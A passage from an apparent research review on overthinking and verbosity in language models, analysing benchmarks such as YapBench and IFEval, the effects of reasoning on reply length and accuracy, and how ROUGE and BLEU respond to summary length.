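Evidence from harder questions also suggests that wasted thinking and lost accuracy are separate problems. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured both in six models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 79% of the thinking was redundant, but thinking to the end lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, only 61% of the thinking was redundant, but thinking to the end lowered accuracy by 17 points.

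Small differences between models' scores on DNR Bench mean little. In the AAAI version, the judge agreed with the researchers' labels on 85% of the human answers, but on only 70% of those the researchers had marked as failures. The people who wrote the answers scored 82% on average.

#### What the instructions changed

The instructions were meant to prevent pointless reasoning, and they nearly reveal what is being tested because they list the faults the prompts contain. Reasoning models still used between 2 and 20 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. In the Indifferent category, the instructions reduced GPT-4o's correct replies from 21 out of 25 to 2, because it no longer responded to the friendly question at the end.

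The preprint also tests a stricter prompt, which adds an instruction to avoid unnecessary reasoning. With this prompt, o3-mini's correct answers rose from 5 to 24 and R1's from 74 to 80, but those of the smallest model trained on R1's traces fell from 31 to 19. Hu and colleagues describe similar behavior in other studies, where models reason despite an instruction to answer directly, or discard a correct answer supplied in the prompt and resume reasoning.

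### Measuring only the reply

YapBench comes closest to measuring the length of conversational replies. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) used it to test 76 models and model settings on 304 prompts. Sixty are vague or nearly empty messages, such as "thanks", "help", "42" or a string of punctuation, for which the best reply is a brief acknowledgment or a request to clarify. Another 126 can be answered with a single fact, and the remaining 118 with one line of code or a single command.

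Borisov and colleagues wrote a shortest sufficient answer to each prompt, called the baseline, so that they could measure excess length directly. If *L* is the length of the model's reply in characters and *B* the length of the baseline, then

YapScore = max(0, *L* − *B*)

The count excludes formatting symbols, as well as the thinking trace when the provider reports it separately. For "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" the baseline is "Jupiter", at 7 characters. A model that replies "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." uses 50, so its YapScore is 43. If the reply also gave the planet's diameter and described its moons, the score could easily reach several hundred.

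The researchers calculate the YapIndex by averaging the median YapScores of the three categories. GPT-5.2's medians are 190 characters on vague messages, 49.5 on facts and 21 on code, which gives an index of 86.8. Its typical excess on factual questions is about as many characters as it takes to turn a bare fact into a sentence.

The indices range from 22.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models tested, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model. Newer models tend to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date is only 0.21. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. They ran without a system prompt, so a chat product built on one of them might behave differently.

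A low score doesn't show that a reply is good. Borisov and colleagues didn't check correctness, reasoning that nearly any chat model can answer these questions, and didn't ask users which replies they preferred. Many people would be happy with a full sentence about Jupiter, and a beginner might want to know what a command does. Still, an index of several hundred is hard to justify on prompts like these. When someone typed only "42", Gemini 3 Flash brought up Douglas Adams, the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and a baseball player's shirt.

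The published examples also show a long trace leading to a short reply. Given only the message "1", Olmo 3.1 Think generated several hundred words of reasoning about what the user might want, then wrote "How can I help you? Ask me anything!" DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned much more briefly, assumed that the user wanted information about the number 1, and gave a worse reply, explaining that 1 is neither prime nor composite.

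### Reasoning versions beside ordinary ones

Fourteen of the models appear on the leaderboard twice, once with reasoning enabled and once without. The table gives the YapIndex for each.

| Model | Ordinary | Reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 89.8 | +3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 | 99.2 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 111.8 | 120.8 | +9.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210.5 | 195.2 | −15.3 |
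| Qwen3-235B | 264.0 | 260.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen-Plus | 267.3 | 800.3 | +533.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 281.2 | 281.0 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285.0 | 278.7 | −6.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 326.3 | 325.5 | −0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 333.2 | 335.2 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 339.3 | 340.8 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426.2 | 215.0 | −211.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 476.2 | 280.5 | −195.7 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 896.3 | 788.3 | −108.0 |

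The index is higher with reasoning in six pairs and lower in eight, and the median change is half a character. Only three models changed by clearly more than the uncertainty that Borisov and colleagues calculate. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote much less with reasoning, and Qwen-Plus wrote much more.

Some pairs may not be real comparisons. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning-plus to reason either way, and its two entries are practically identical. Claude Haiku 4.5 has identical medians under both settings for facts and for code, so it may have seldom used its thinking on such easy prompts. Qwen-Plus's median excess on simple factual questions rose suspiciously, from about 120 characters to more than 1,100. It may really have become that wordy, or some of its thinking text may have ended up in the visible reply.

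Given these results, switching on reasoning probably doesn't generally lengthen the typical reply to a trivial message. Reasoning training could still affect length under both settings, but these results wouldn't show it, because each pair compares two settings of the same finished model.

### Typical replies and worst cases

Borisov and colleagues conclude that reasoning modes do not uniformly increase typical verbosity, and their medians support this. They add that these modes "plausibly increase worst-case over-generation." Medians can't show the second claim, because a median doesn't depend on how long the longest replies are.

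Suppose a model's answers to five questions are 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 characters longer than necessary. The median and mean excess are both 50. With reasoning on, the excesses are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 1,000. The median falls to 30 and the mean rises to 222, so reasoning appears to make the model terser by the median but far wordier by the mean. The two measures also moved in opposite directions in Yin and colleagues' training experiment, where the median reply on Arena-Hard got longer while the mean got shorter.

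The median length is the better guide to what one person will probably see after one question, while the mean is more useful to a developer who pays by the token. Estimating how often a regular user will get a page of text after typing "ok" requires the upper percentiles, such as the length that only one reply in twenty exceeds.

The paper promises such percentiles but doesn't report any. Its only evidence from means is YapTax, the average cost of the tokens beyond the baseline, in dollars per 1,000 prompts. Borisov and colleagues list only the ten highest figures, which allow some comparison for three models:

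- Nova 2 Lite, made by Amazon, costs $1.96 with reasoning. The ordinary version isn't in the top ten, so it can't cost more than $1.20. The mean excess therefore rose by well over half, assuming the same price per token, even though the YapIndex fell.
- Claude Opus 4.5 went the other way, from $1.52 to $1.44 with reasoning, while its YapIndex rose slightly.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the same figure under both settings to four decimal places. Since its medians differ, this may be a copying error.

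Nova's results are what one would expect if reasoning occasionally causes a very long reply, though stray thinking text could have the same effect. With one model supporting the claim and one against it, the evidence is limited. The claim is a reasonable guess, and the researchers could easily check it, since they must have the length of every reply.

### Asking for fewer words

A user who wants a short answer can ask for one. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), instructions in the prompt shortened the replies of almost all the models tested, and the most effective one cut length by about 60%. It is less clear whether shorter replies are also more accurate.

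*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a large gain. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. The brevity experiment used only those 115 problems and seven of the models, four large and three small. In the brief condition, Hakim asked for fewer than 50 words on mathematics problems, at most ten words on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and a letter with one sentence of explanation on multiple-choice questions. A third condition allowed only the answer.

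| Prompt | Large models, accuracy | Small models, accuracy | Large models, median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 84.4% | 197 |
| Brief | 66.5% | 81.3% | 78 |
| Answer only | 61.7% | 69.5% | 57 |

The large models gained 26.3 percentage points from being brief and somewhat less from giving only the answer, so a little working seems to help. They overtook the small models on the mathematics problems and one set of science questions, but brevity did not narrow the gap on the questions about a passage. Hakim suggests that these questions need the extra words because the model has to combine several sentences.

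The gain probably overstates the general effect of brevity. Hakim chose problems that large models had failed under one wording, so almost any change of wording might have raised their scores. A control prompt with different wording but no request for brevity would have tested this. Hakim acknowledges that the narrowing of the gap is an upper bound, because the chosen large models started with an unusually big deficit. Even at face value, the gain is about 30 problems, or 2% of the original 1,485, and the experiment didn't test whether brevity would lower scores on the rest.

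Scoring may also have favored short replies. The ordinary multiple-choice prompt was a question followed by "Answer:", and a program marked a reply wrong if it couldn't find a clearly stated choice. The brief prompt asked for the letter outright. Models also had to stop at 512 tokens, so some long replies may have ended before reaching an answer. Hakim checked 200 responses and found that the program read 98.5% of them correctly, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. The gap between large and small models narrowed especially sharply on a set of easy school science questions, from 71 points to 19. It seems unlikely that over-reasoning caused models with at least 32 billion parameters to miss so many easy questions.

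Requests for brevity can also make replies less reliable. Giskard, a Paris company that tests AI models, ran a benchmark called Phare on models from eight developers. In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) reports that leading models gave confident answers with invented details, particularly when a prompt involved misinformation. According to the news site DIGIT, Giskard's researchers found that instructions such as "answer this question briefly" made most models less factual, and in the worst cases made them 20% less resistant to making things up. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Hakim's results. A shorter solution to an easy sum gives a model fewer chances to make a mistake, but correcting a false assumption in a question usually takes more words than accepting it.

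None of the seven models in Hakim's experiment was a reasoning model. They wrote their reasoning in the reply, so asking for a shorter reply also reduced the reasoning. A reasoning model can in principle keep its reasoning and still answer briefly.

OpenAI lets developers set reasoning effort and verbosity separately. According to Microsoft's documentation, verbosity in GPT-5 can be low, medium or high, and according to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6, effort ranges from none to max. A developer could combine high effort with low verbosity for a hard question that has a one-line answer, and turn both down for an easy question such as what the capital of Australia is.

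YapBench would be a good way to test how well verbosity controls work. Borisov and colleagues say they ran paired tests of both these controls and reasoning modes, but their leaderboard includes only the reasoning pairs.

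## The same model with thinking switched on and off

Some open models can run with thinking on or off, which lets a researcher test the effect of thinking within a single model. When one Qwen3 model gets the same message in both modes, the prompts differ only in the empty, closed thinking block that turns thinking off, so any consistent difference in the replies is caused by the switch. Comparing a reasoning product with an ordinary chat product can't isolate this effect, because the two usually also differ in size, training data and system prompt.

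Comparing the same model with thinking on and off shows what thinking does at answer time. As with the paired models in YapBench, it can't show how reasoning training changed the weights that both modes share. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (An Yang, Anfeng Li and colleagues, 2025), the Qwen team at Alibaba trained its flagship models on long reasoning traces, then on checkable problems with reinforcement learning, and only then taught them to answer without thinking. A final round of reinforcement learning changed both modes again. If all this training had doubled the typical reply from 100 words to 200 in both modes, an on/off comparison would find no difference.

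The switch may also do more than add or remove a reasoning trace. When the Qwen team trained the models to use both modes, the thinking examples were answers to reasoning problems, while the non-thinking examples also covered creative writing, role-play and translation. On the team's test of writing to a requested length, Qwen3-32B scores 73.5 with thinking and 87.3 without. Thinking might lower the score, or the non-thinking mode might have been trained on more writing of this kind.

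*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) finds that models with both modes still do some reasoning when thinking is turned off, which is consistent with the thinking leakage in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The test also requires the two modes to share weights. Qwen later released separate Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507 models, and comparing those again means comparing two products.

### Instructions that a program can check

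*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) is the most detailed study of how replies change when thinking is switched on or off. It uses IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas" or "at least 300 words". Five Qwen3 models and four Tencent Hunyuan models answered every prompt with thinking on and with it off. Senthil Kumar removed the thinking traces before scoring, so the results concern only the replies. A reply passes if it follows every instruction in its prompt.

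| Model | Passed, thinking off | Passed, thinking on | Change in points | Fail → pass with thinking | Pass → fail with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48% | 58.96% | −3.52 | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01% | 70.61% | −2.40 | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05% | 73.75% | −1.30 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52% | 75.97% | −0.55 | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16% | 73.94% | −2.22 | 4.6% | 6.8% |
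| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06% | 49.72% | +1.66 | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37% | 64.70% | +3.33 | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40% | 63.40% | 0.00 | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98% | 72.46% | +1.48 | 10.4% | 8.5% |

Thinking slightly lowered the score of every Qwen3 model and raised the scores of three Hunyuan models. The changes in average score understate how many prompts switched between passing and failing, which was 10% to 20% for Qwen3. Qwen3-14B passed only three fewer prompts with thinking on, but 29 went from pass to fail and 26 from fail to pass.

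Some of those changes probably have nothing to do with thinking. One stray word can decide whether a reply passes, and the study doesn't measure how many results would change if a model answered twice in the same mode. Senthil Kumar repeated the Qwen3 runs with two other random seeds and got nearly the same averages. But the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so changing the seed could have almost no effect.

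The use of greedy decoding also casts doubt on the overall loss for Qwen3. Qwen tells users not to use greedy decoding in thinking mode because it can cause worse performance and "endless repetitions". In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which uses the recommended random sampling, all five model sizes score higher on IFEval with thinking on, by 0.6 to 4.3 points. These are the developer's own figures, and the sampling settings differed slightly between modes, but the results still make it hard to argue that thinking generally makes Qwen3 worse at following instructions.

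Other on/off comparisons are also mixed. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), which tests instructions that go against a model's training habits, finds that Qwen3 does better with thinking on. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) reports that thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score from 67.2 to 51.5 on Multi-IF, a test of instructions given over several turns, but lowered Gemma 4 31B's by only 1.5 points. The models could use 4,096 tokens per turn with thinking and 1,024 without, so a long trace may have left Qwen too little room to finish its reply. Both models gained about one point from thinking when scores were averaged over seven dialogue benchmarks.

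### Planning and precision

Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types of instruction into three groups. The five planning types require the model to keep track of the whole reply, for example to reach a minimum word count or limit how often a letter appears. The nine precision types, such as avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase, are failed by a single slip. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models' pass rate rose by 5.3 points for planning and fell by 8.5 for precision. Thinking had no stable effect on the other eleven types.

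One planning prompt asks for two poems about the joy of dyed hair, with at least 300 words in total. A model with thinking on can set aside 150 words for each poem before it starts writing. A plan helps much less with a precision instruction like "no commas", because the rule is easy to understand but the model can break it in any sentence of the reply.

Planning a reply in the thinking trace does not guarantee that the reply follows the instruction. Qwen3-1.7B planned two poems of 150 words each, wrote 247 words in total, and added "(Word count: 300)". Another prompt asked for a staff evaluation form with fewer than six letter i's. Qwen3-4B counted the i's in its headings over a long trace, then ended its reply by reporting a total of five, but the reply contained 69. These failures are hand-picked, but in a broader check, a separate model scored how closely each trace dealt with the instruction,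 and the score had almost no correlation with success on planning instructions (*r* ≈ 0.02).

Senthil Kumar defined the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, and counted a type as precision only if it got consistently worse with thinking. The opposite signs for Qwen3 are therefore partly a result of the grouping. Hunyuan is a fairer test because the groups were already fixed. In all four Hunyuan models, planning improved by 10.6 to 20.1 points and precision worsened by 5.3 to 9.6 points. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to Qwen3, though four models from one developer aren't independent tests. They also used greedy decoding, as Qwen3 did.

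The explanation is less certain than the pattern, because writing a set number of paragraphs or bullet points also takes counting and planning, yet neither type showed a stable effect.

#### Copying activations between modes

Senthil Kumar also tried to trace the changed results to the model's processing of the prompt. For each instruction that the model followed in only one mode, internal activations on the prompt from the successful run replaced those in the failed run, and the model then wrote a new reply. At least one such replacement led the model to follow the instruction in 52% of precision cases and 31% of planning cases. Senthil Kumar suggests that the model often has what it needs for precision before it starts thinking, while planning depends more on the thinking trace.

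However, the copying should have changed almost nothing. In a model like Qwen3, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The two prompts are identical up to the empty thinking block at the end, and the copying stopped before that block. The copied activations should therefore match the ones they replaced, apart from rounding. The choice of layer or component also made little difference, as expected if the copying had no effect.

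A simpler explanation is that many of these failed replies would pass if the model just wrote them again. If so, much of the 10% to 20% is noise.

### Typical replies and a few very long ones

Thinking barely changed the length of the typical Qwen3 reply, except in the smallest model. The table gives the word counts, excluding the thinking traces.

| Qwen3 model | Change in median with thinking | Change in mean with thinking | Median words, off → on |
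|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | +16 | +67 | 153 → 169 |
| 4B | −9 | +34 | 172 → 163 |
| 8B | −2 | +14 | 173 → 171 |
| 14B | −9 | +11 | 173 → 164 |
| 32B | −7 | +21 | 179 → 172 |

In the four larger models, the median reply length fell while the mean rose, so a few replies probably became very long. For Qwen3-32B, the mean rose by 21 words over 541 prompts, or about 11,400 words in total, which a dozen replies could account for if each were 950 words longer. Borisov and colleagues suspected this kind of long tail in YapBench.

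The long replies may come from the setup rather than from thinking itself. Greedy decoding can make a model repeat itself, and a few hundred repeated sentences would raise the mean reply length without changing the median.

Some of the extra words may come from thinking traces rather than replies. The activation experiment removes traces with a pattern that matches only thinking blocks with a closing marker. If the main scoring used the same pattern, it would have counted any unclosed trace as a reply. Such a trace would be very long and would almost certainly break a rule like "no commas". Checking the lengths of individual replies would show whether this happened, as would a rerun with the recommended sampling.

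### Comparing only replies of similar length

A longer reply has more places for a forbidden comma, so length alone might explain the loss on precision instructions. Senthil Kumar checked this by keeping only the cases where a model's two replies to a prompt had similar word counts. With a 20% limit, for example, a 170-word reply with thinking off is kept only if the reply with thinking on has roughly 136 to 204 words.

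| Allowed difference in length | Cases kept | Planning | Precision | No stable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | +5.3 | −8.5 | +0.6 |
| 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 | +1.9 |

When only pairs of replies matched on length are compared, the loss on precision drops from 8.5 points to between 1.6 and 2.3, while most of the gain on planning remains. Thinking itself changed the lengths, so dropping the unmatched pairs removes the cases in which thinking had the most effect. The comparison therefore can't establish that length causes about three-quarters of the precision loss.

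A prompt might ask for a reply entirely in lowercase, and with thinking on, the model might get stuck and repeat a paragraph that contains capital letters. The reply would be far too long, but the capital letters would break the rule at any length. In another case, the model might add two unnecessary sentences, one of which contains a forbidden comma, so the extra length would cause the failure. The check drops both replies, so the loss shrinks whether or not the extra length caused the failure.

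The 20% limit also changes the mix of cases, keeping 49% of them for Qwen3-14B but only 36% for Qwen3-1.7B, the model whose replies grew most. Senthil Kumar therefore treats the result as a robustness check, not a causal estimate. A better experiment would control length directly, for instance by asking for the same number of words in both modes.

### Working that spills into the reply

*Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 model configurations on questions about images, with thinking on and off. A model judge saw only the visible replies and flagged those with leaked reasoning, needless repetition, contradictions or explanations that merely imitate reasoning. All 25 configurations had more flagged replies with thinking off. Turning thinking on reduced the share of flagged replies from 50% to 1% for Kimi-K2.6 and from 5% to 0.8% for GPT-5.5.

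These rates are much higher than they would be in everyday use, because the team chose prompts that tended to provoke such faults, especially with thinking off. Even so, they show that thinking can make a reply cleaner by letting the model do its working outside the reply.

Wang and colleagues also changed the models' weights, which stay the same in an on/off comparison. They trained two Qwen3-VL models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and tested them with thinking off before and after. The share of flagged replies rose from 44% to 52% in the 4B model and from 37% to 44% in the 8B model, mostly because of more repetition and leaked reasoning. When they added a small penalty for these faults to the reward, the shares after training were 38% for the 4B model and 30% for the 8B model. On a wider set of benchmarks, the penalty lowered accuracy by about two points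 in the 4B model and less than one in the 8B model.

### Reasoning models and the chat models they came from

Researchers can also compare a reasoning model with the chat model it was built from. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) did this for four models, each made by fine-tuning a finished chat model on long reasoning traces. The study appeared at AAAI, and its code is public as FreeEvalLM.

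Zhao and colleagues measured helpfulness with IFEval, MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions), LiveBench's language, data and instruction tasks, and MT-Bench, in which GPT-4o rates replies to two-turn chats from 1 to 10. For harmlessness, they measured how often a model refused openly harmful requests (StrongReject) and disguised ones (WildJailbreak). The table shows three of these measures and the average reply length, excluding the trace.

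| Reasoning model | IFEval, chat → reasoning | MT-Bench | Harmful requests refused, StrongReject | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 67.8 → 34.2 | 7.94 → 7.33 | 95% → 37% | 399 → 402 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 77.3 → 54.2 | 8.32 → 8.16 | 95% → 46% | 350 → 385 |
| s1.1-32B | 77.3 → 37.3 | 8.32 → 7.98 | 95% → 49% | 350 → 636 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.8 → 76.9 | 8.11 → 8.03 | 96% → 89% | 385 → 320 |

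All four models got much worse at following exact instructions, and three of them refused fewer than half of the openly harmful requests, down from about 95%. Their chat ratings fell far less. In one IFEval failure, R1-Distill-Llama-70B interpreted the task correctly and planned its five steps well, but added an extra "the" to a closing sentence that had to match a given phrase.

Reply length stayed about the same in one model, rose by 10% in another, fell by 17% in a third and rose by 82% in s1.1-32B. The traces averaged between roughly 870 and 2,700 tokens, so most of the text these models learned to add was in the trace. The averages mix very different tasks, and because refusals are short, a model that stops refusing harmful requests will also write more.

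The losses may come from the narrow training data rather than from learning to reason. Fine-tuning on any narrow set of examples can make a model forget other skills, and these examples were mostly reasoning problems. Training the same chat models on short answers to the same problems would have distinguished between the two explanations.

#### Less thinking, or none

Zhao and colleagues then kept the weights fixed and changed the reasoning trace. They cut it off partway, replaced it with a summary written by GPT-4o, or forced the models to skip it. They also included QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

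| Model | IFEval with full trace | No trace | Summary | StrongReject refusals with full trace | No trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 32.7 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 37% | 80% | 51% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 54.2 | 37.3 | 47.9 | 46% | 89% | 65% |
| s1.1-32B | 37.3 | 42.3 | 54.2 | 49% | 65% | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 75.6 | 63.2 | 70.8 | 89% | 99% | 94% |
| QwQ-32B | 75.6 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 95% | 98% | 93% |

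Skipping the trace restored many of the refusals. R1-Distill-Llama-70B refused 28% of the disguised requests with the trace and 89% without it, while its original chat model refused 20%. But these tests include no harmless requests, so they can't show whether the models also began to refuse things they should answer.

Zhao and colleagues overstate their results when they say that summaries consistently made the models more helpful. On IFEval, summaries helped s1.1-32B a great deal and QwQ-32B slightly, but made the other three models worse. GPT-4o may also have corrected mistakes while summarizing, so the gains may not come purely from shorter thinking. Cutting the trace off early often worked better than using the full trace, but the best cutoff varied by benchmark. Picking the best of several cutoffs after seeing the results makes early stopping look better than it would be in use.

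Skipping or summarizing the reasoning trace left s1.1-32B's IFEval score far below the original chat model's 77.3, which suggests that long thinking at answer time isn't the whole problem. Part of the remaining gap may exist because s1.1-32B wasn't trained to answer without a trace. But fine-tuning probably also changed the weights in ways that hurt replies whether or not the model thinks first, and that damage wouldn't show up in an on/off comparison.

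## Dialogue summaries and word-overlap scores

Summarising a conversation is a good test of over-reasoning because the task is to keep what matters and leave out the rest. *Reasoning or Not?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares dialogue summaries by three reasoning models and three ordinary chat models from the same companies. The reasoning models almost always scored lower, and the paper describes them as prone to wordy summaries and factual errors.

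Most of those scores come from overlap metrics, which count the words a summary shares with one that a person wrote. These metrics are sensitive to length by design, so a summary longer than the reference can score lower even if readers would like it just as much. Wordiness may explain some of the reasoning models' lower scores, but in much of the study their summaries were about the same length or shorter and still scored lower.

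### What ROUGE and BLEU count

ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, comes in several versions. The simplest, ROUGE-1, counts single words. Let *c* be the number of words in the model's summary, *r* the number in the reference and *m* the number of matches between them. A repeated word earns a second match only if the reference also repeats it. Then

precision = *m* / *c*

recall = *m* / *r*

F1 = 2*m* / (*c* + *r*)

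Precision is the share of the summary that matches the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that appears in the summary. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two. ROUGE-2 computes these scores from pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L computes them from the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

BLEU comes from machine translation and is built on precision. For each *n* from 1 to 4, *p*ₙ is the share of the model's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

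BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ *p*₂ *p*₃ *p*₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if *c* > *r*, and exp(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise

Without the penalty for short texts, a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to match the reference. With it, a text half as long as its reference keeps 37% of its score. The formula has no penalty for long texts because extra words already lower precision.

### How the scores change as a text grows

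Suppose a reference has 20 words and a model's summary contains 10 of them. The table shows how the scores change as the summary gets longer without adding any matching words. BLEU-1 is BLEU with single words only.

| Words in the summary | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
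| 80 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Adding words to a summary never lowers its recall, so scoring by recall alone would reward a model for copying the whole dialogue. F1 drops with each word that adds no overlap with the reference. Adding such words raises BLEU-1 until the summary is as long as the reference, then lowers it.

Real summaries gain some matches as they get longer, but an added word raises ROUGE-1 F1, on average, only if its chance of matching the reference is greater than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.48, about one added word in four has to match. Matching gets harder as a summary grows longer than its reference, because fewer unmatched reference words are left.

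A summary's length also limits its score. Even if it contains every word of the reference, it can't score above 2*r* / (*c* + *r*), where *c* is the length of the summary and *r* is the length of the reference. A summary three times as long as the reference can score at most 0.5.

### Two summaries of a car accident

Jin and colleagues illustrate the wordiness of reasoning models with a short chat from SAMSum, a collection of messenger-style conversations with human-written summaries. Oli reports a car accident on Circle Drive and mentions having tried to reach the Circle Mall. Pavel adds that it's on the news and that nobody died, and Katie is relieved.

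The human reference summary begins "There has been an accident on Circle Drive, near Circle Mall" and adds "There are no fatalities." DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model, wrote "There was a car accident on Circle Drive" and added "but thankfully there were no deaths." DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on the same base, used twice as many words: "Oli informs Katie and Pavel about a car accident on Circle Drive near Circle ..."

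The scores below ignore capitals and punctuation, treat "it's" as one word and use no stemming. On that count the reference has 15 words.

| Summary | Words | Matches | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28 | 9 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

V3's seven matches are "there" (twice), "accident", "on", "Circle", "Drive" and "no". R1's nine are "accident", "on", "Circle" (twice), "Drive", "near", "Mall", "no" and "fatalities". R1 recovers more of the reference but gets a lower ROUGE-1 score because 19 of its words have no match in the reference. Splitting "it's" into two words lowers R1's F1 to 0.41 and makes no other important difference.

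A small cut to R1 would change the ranking. Deleting its first six words, which name the three friends, would leave all nine matches in place and raise its F1 to 0.49, just ahead of V3. R1 is already ahead on ROUGE-2 and BLEU because it reproduces the full seven-word run from "accident" to "Mall". V3's "deaths" doesn't count as a match because the reference writer chose "fatalities", although Pavel used "deaths".

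R1's summary is also more accurate than Jin and colleagues suggest. They mark the attempt to reach the mall as a possible hallucination in R1's trace and argue that it carried over into the summary. But Oli mentions the attempt in the chat, and the summary, like the reference, says only that the accident was near the mall.

The extra words are the names and Katie's relief. A reader who only wants to know what happened doesn't need them, so they are probably excess length. But over-reasoning may not be the cause. R1's trace contains a remark that the example summaries in the prompt mention who is involved. A trace isn't always a reliable guide to why a model wrote something, but this one suggests that R1 was copying that convention from the examples.

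### What people thought of replies of different lengths

The effect of length on overlap metrics was known long before reasoning models existed. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) had volunteers rate 100 replies to Twitter conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. They then compared replies within about six words of the reference's length with replies that were further off. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison with ROUGE on 616 replies.

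| Measure | Close to the reference length | Further from it | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1, 2016 | 0.172 | 0.101 | < 0.01 |
| METEOR, 2016 | 0.239 | 0.207 | < 0.01 |
| Human rating, 2016 | 2.66 | 2.57 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE, 2017 | 0.042 | 0.031 | < 0.01 |
| Human rating, 2017 | 2.67 | 2.70 | 0.83 |

METEOR is an overlap metric that also counts synonyms as matches. All three metrics gave higher scores to replies near the reference length than to other replies, while people rated the two groups about equally. BLEU-2 showed no significant difference in the 2017 data, but it gave almost every reply a score near zero.

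These results don't show that people are indifferent to length. Both tests measure distance from the reference, so a reply ten words shorter than the reference counts the same as one ten words longer. Lowe and colleagues also report that raters tended to prefer shorter replies, which are often generic enough to suit many conversations. However, the correlation they give for this is positive, 0.27, which read literally would mean that raters preferred longer replies. The replies were also tweets, so the results don't show how readers would react to a 300-word reply when 65 words would be enough.

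#### One reference among many good replies

A more basic problem with overlap scores in conversation is that a message can have many good replies. Liu and colleagues give the example of a friend who suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and proposes something active. A model's reply that agrees and mentions a new film about Turing is just as sensible, but it shares no words with the reference and gets a BLEU score of zero. Similarly, if the reference for the earlier train question were "Ten past nine should be fine", the reply "Leave by about 9:10" would score zero.

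Overlap metrics also don't take the preceding conversation into account. Lowe and colleagues point out that if the friend had instead asked about good recent movies, the reply about doing something active would no longer make sense, yet its score against the same reference wouldn't change.

Such cases are common. In the 2017 test, people rated 237 replies at 4 or higher, and 146 of those scored below 2 on both BLEU-2 and ROUGE when the metrics were converted to the same scale. Across all 4,104 replies, the rank correlation between ROUGE and the human ratings was 0.06. The 2016 study had found a higher correlation of 0.36 for BLEU-2 on Twitter, but the data processing had left speaker tags at the start of every reply, and these counted as matches. When Lowe and colleagues removed the tags, the correlation fell to 0.07.

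Summaries suit these metrics better because the dialogue determines which names and events any good summary must mention. Writers still differ over which details to include and how to phrase them. Mei, Zuo and colleagues argue in *Beyond Overlap Metrics* that ROUGE and a related metric that compares meanings reward surface imitation of the references more than gains in faithfulness.

### Six models and four sets of dialogues

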